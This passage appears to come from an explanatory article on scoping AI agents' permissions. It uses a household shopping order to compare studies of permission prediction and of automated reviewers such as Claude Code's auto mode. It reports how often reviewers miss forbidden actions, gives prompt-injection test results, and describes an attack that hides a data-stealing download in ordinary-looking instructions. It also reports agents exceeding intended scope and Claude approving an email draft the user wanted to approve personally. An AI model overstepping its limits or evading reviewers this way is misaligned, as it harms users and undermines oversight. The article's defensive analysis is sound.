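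The software can also rule out sending mail and changing passwords, because no step of the task needs them. It can fill some gaps from the shop account, which holds the usual brands and a default address. It shouldn't fill them from web pages or emails, since an attacker may have written those. The account has no record of when the household wants the arrangement to end, so the software has to ask or use a default. One question before the first order could cover most of the gaps: "Usual brands, home address, the card ending 4417, until March 5?"

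Software can also leave out a permission the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that predict which permissions a task needs. A small model trained for the job removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%. When Haiku allowed too much, it left more unnecessary permissions in place than the small model did. If a weekly order lacks a permission, it fails in the first week and the user can correct it, but an unnecessary permission could go unnoticed for months.

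### Predicting what the user would allow

If a request doesn't specify every limit, the user's earlier choices could supply the rest. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can predict which personal data someone would let an agent share. They asked 205 US adults, two of whom gave invalid responses, to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about permissions in areas such as travel, shopping and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

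Participants' choices varied by subject. They chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment, 32.2% about shopping and 22.2% about finance. Choices also varied within a subject. For travel tasks, participants chose "always" in 43.9% of answers about the calendar, compared with 17.8% for online file storage, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans.

Individuals were more consistent, especially in entertainment, where about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32–44% did. About 70% of pairs who saw the same requests made the same choice for at least 60% of the data. Participants disagreed most about sensitive items. They split almost evenly on account credentials and payment details, so it is hard to predict from other people's choices whether a particular user would share a card number.

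Participants did not always choose well. When they mistakenly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Only 3% of participants always limited their sharing to what the task needed. Software that learns from such choices can also learn to over-share.

#### How the prediction works

Wu and colleagues combined collaborative filtering with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, finds people who made similar choices and predicts that they will also agree on new requests. The language model receives the most confident of these predictions and a description of the user: age range, education, gender, experience with AI, attitude to privacy and past decisions. It then outputs "allow" or "deny", with its level of confidence.

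The researchers tested this on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, always predicting answers to questions that the system hadn't seen. It was right 85.1% of the time. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that the person had refused, and refused 14.8% of those the person had allowed. People in the test allowed 69% of requests, so 100 typical decisions would turn out like this:

```
The person would allow 69 and refuse 31.

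wrongly granted:   31 × 15.2% = about 5
wrongly refused:   69 × 14.8% = about 10
correct:           about 85
```

A more private person, who would refuse 50 of the 100, could expect about eight wrong grants if the error rates stayed the same. The ten wrong refusals are irritating, but the user notices them because the agent stops or asks. The five wrong grants matter more because the data leaves the account before the user can object. The count also gives every error equal weight, although wrongly sharing a passport scan is much more serious than wrongly sharing a film preference.

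The system can make fewer errors by deciding only when it is confident. With a strict confidence threshold, it was 94.4% accurate but decided only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user.

The system needs some of a user's past decisions to be useful. Without any, it was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than allowing everything, which would have matched 69% of the choices. Past decisions on one to four questions raised accuracy to 77.7%. Accuracy also varied by user, from 100% for 12.7% of users to an average of 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted least accurately. For payment details, which a shopping agent needs, accuracy was 59.1%, mostly because the system refused when the user would have agreed.

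These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The test used only "always" and "never" answers, but participants asked to be consulted again a little more than half the time, so the test left out the hardest decisions. The scenarios were also imaginary, so nobody lost anything by sharing too much.

### Turning one decision into a rule

Software can also generalise from a single choice. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built Janus, a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. They implemented six "permission assistants" and ran each in three scenarios. According to Zhou and Zhang, Janus applies the user's lasting rules first and passes anything those rules don't approve to the permission assistant, which can consult the user.

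One assistant turns a decision about a single case into a broader rule. Yan notes that in the Janus evaluation, a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one. For example, the household might approve a $60 bag of cat food because the usual one is out of stock. If the software records "allow cat food up to $60", the agent can buy the expensive bag every week, including when a seller lies about the stock. A narrower rule, such as "allow this bag when the shop's own records show the usual one is unavailable", would be safer, but the agent would have to ask for approval more often.

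Brigham and colleagues found that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI assistance can make the decisions less work. No assistant did best everywhere. But the study used three versions of simulated users, and the researchers stress that a design has to allow for real behaviour such as permission fatigue.

Simulated users may be a poor guide to real ones. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, gave nine language models descriptions of 1,000 real people from five privacy studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The best model matched a person's actual answer 40.4% of the time, on questions that usually had four or five options. The descriptions covered experience with AI, attitudes to privacy and sometimes demographics, but not earlier choices on similar questions. Larger models and more reasoning hardly helped. These results don't show that the Janus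 comparisons are wrong, since simulated users can still reveal how a design behaves when someone approves everything, but a study with people should come before a product relies on those comparisons.

### A second model that reviews each action

An automated reviewer judges an action when the agent proposes it, so the reviewer doesn't have to predict the whole task. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

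In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked dangerous commands far more often than the testers did. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

The reviewer does much worse when an action looks ordinary but goes beyond what the user meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) created AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software maintenance, such as clearing out old files or cancelling jobs. Each request has a clear goal but is deliberately ambiguous about its exact extent or risk. They ran the requests through Claude Code's auto mode and checked 253 actions against an answer key. Of the actions that should have been stopped, 81% went ahead.

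Part of the problem was that 36.8% of actions never reached the reviewer. Auto mode didn't check changes to files inside the user's project, and agents sometimes edited a file when the usual command wasn't available. Of the 160 actions it did see, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate in real use. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their unusually ambiguous tasks, so the 81% figure isn't an estimate for everyday work.

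#### Limits the reviewer never received

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
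| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the permitted actions than of the forbidden ones, although the differences could be due to chance. Stronger reviewing models didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to help, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the detailed second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

The main reason was that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the reviewer had no way to know that.

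Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the missing limits, such as the owner and project. On the same actions, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents improved too, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

The added sentences came from the answer key, so, unlike a household's instructions, they were always complete and correct. The reviewers also sometimes ignored limits they had recognised. In 30 cases, Codex's reviewer rated an action as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved the action in 16 of those cases, nearly always on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. A reviewer that reasons this way could approve an unwanted $12 membership because the user can cancel it.

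The weekly order has the same gap. A reviewer would probably notice an agent emailing a bank code to a stranger, but it couldn't tell that a saved address was the user's old flat unless the request or the account included that information.

### Should software decide?

The case for automation is that people handle frequent prompts badly. In Yan's experiment, automated review also stopped more overreach than standing rules did. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

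Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that a reviewer is better than constantly prompting the user, but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. Willison also describes an attack that may be hard for any reviewer to catch, in which the instructions for testing a program include an ordinary-looking step that downloads a tool for stealing data. Willison would rather keep harmful tools and private data away from the agent altogether.

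Attackers can target the reviewer as well as the agent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without the reviewer, so the test shows little about what the reviewer adds. In separate tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer missed 7% of attacks written to find its weaknesses, even after improvements.

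A reviewer that receives no untrusted text is harder to mislead, but it also has less information to judge by. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code receive the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not what the agent's tools return. If the agent proposes to cancel job 4127, such a reviewer can't check who owns it. In a common test procedure that stated the limits, models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they weren't given the tool results and 4% when they were. For a shop order, the safer source of this information is the shop's own record, supplied as separate fields rather than as page text.

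Prediction has a similar weakness, because anyone who can alter the record of past choices can influence later ones. Wu and colleagues assume the prediction software is trustworthy and leave its secure deployment to others. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, argues in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* that the infrastructure may be a bigger vulnerability than the permission system.

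Automated decisions are also easy to hide from the user, as when Claude approved an email draft that the user had asked to approve personally. A product could avoid this by listing every automatic approval with its reason and letting the user reverse the rule behind it. The list wouldn't recover data already sent, but the user would learn of a mistaken approval before the agent repeated it.

### The provider's interest in broad access

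The company that sets the defaults usually benefits when the agent can do more. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and that the mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours. Longer runs mean more use of a product Anthropic sells, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. This doesn't make its safety figures wrong, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's share of their usage.

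The two kinds of error also affect a provider differently. If a limit is too tight, the agent fails in front of a customer, who may switch to a competitor. If the limit is too loose, the loss comes later and often falls on the user, the shop or the bank. A well-publicised theft could still do a provider great damage, so it has some reason to be careful, but repeated charges for $12 memberships might not hurt it much.

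Few researchers design for this conflict. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one treats the agent's provider or platform as a possible adversary. A limit enforced by the user's bank or email service reduces the problem, because the agent's provider can't loosen it in an update. But companies that hold users' accounts have their own interests too. A shop, for example, profits from larger orders, so it isn't ideal for the shop to set a household's spending cap.

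### Hard limits with prediction inside them

A mixed design sets fixed limits to prevent the worst outcomes and lets software decide only within them. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines one for companies. An employee's role sets the maximum permissions an agent can have, a model selects the ones the current task needs, and company policy forbids certain combinations. Anthropic's auto mode has "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a model still has to recognise that an action belongs in that category, so this limit is less firm than a card issuer's cap.

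For the weekly order, the division could be:

- **Fixed by the card issuer:** Corner Pantry only, $80 a payment and $400 a month.
- **Fixed by the shop, if it offers the controls:** the home address, no gift cards and an end date.
- **Left to software:** brands, quantities, substitutes and whether to skip a week.
- **Referred to the user:** anything the software is unsure about, and any change to the fixed limits.

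The software may narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them. A wrong guess could therefore lead the agent to buy the wrong cat food, but the agent still can't spend more than $80 on an order. Progent, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly requires approval before a policy expands.

Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement. Janus combines lasting rules with an assistant, but it was tested only with simulated users. Yang and colleagues combined stated limits with automated review, but the limits were text for a model to follow and were designed to be complete. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a full mixed design with consumers using their own accounts.

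The mailbox is harder to protect this way because no figure like $80 caps the harm from one wrongly shared message. The outer limit has to be on what the agent can read, and the forwarding rule already sets that limit.
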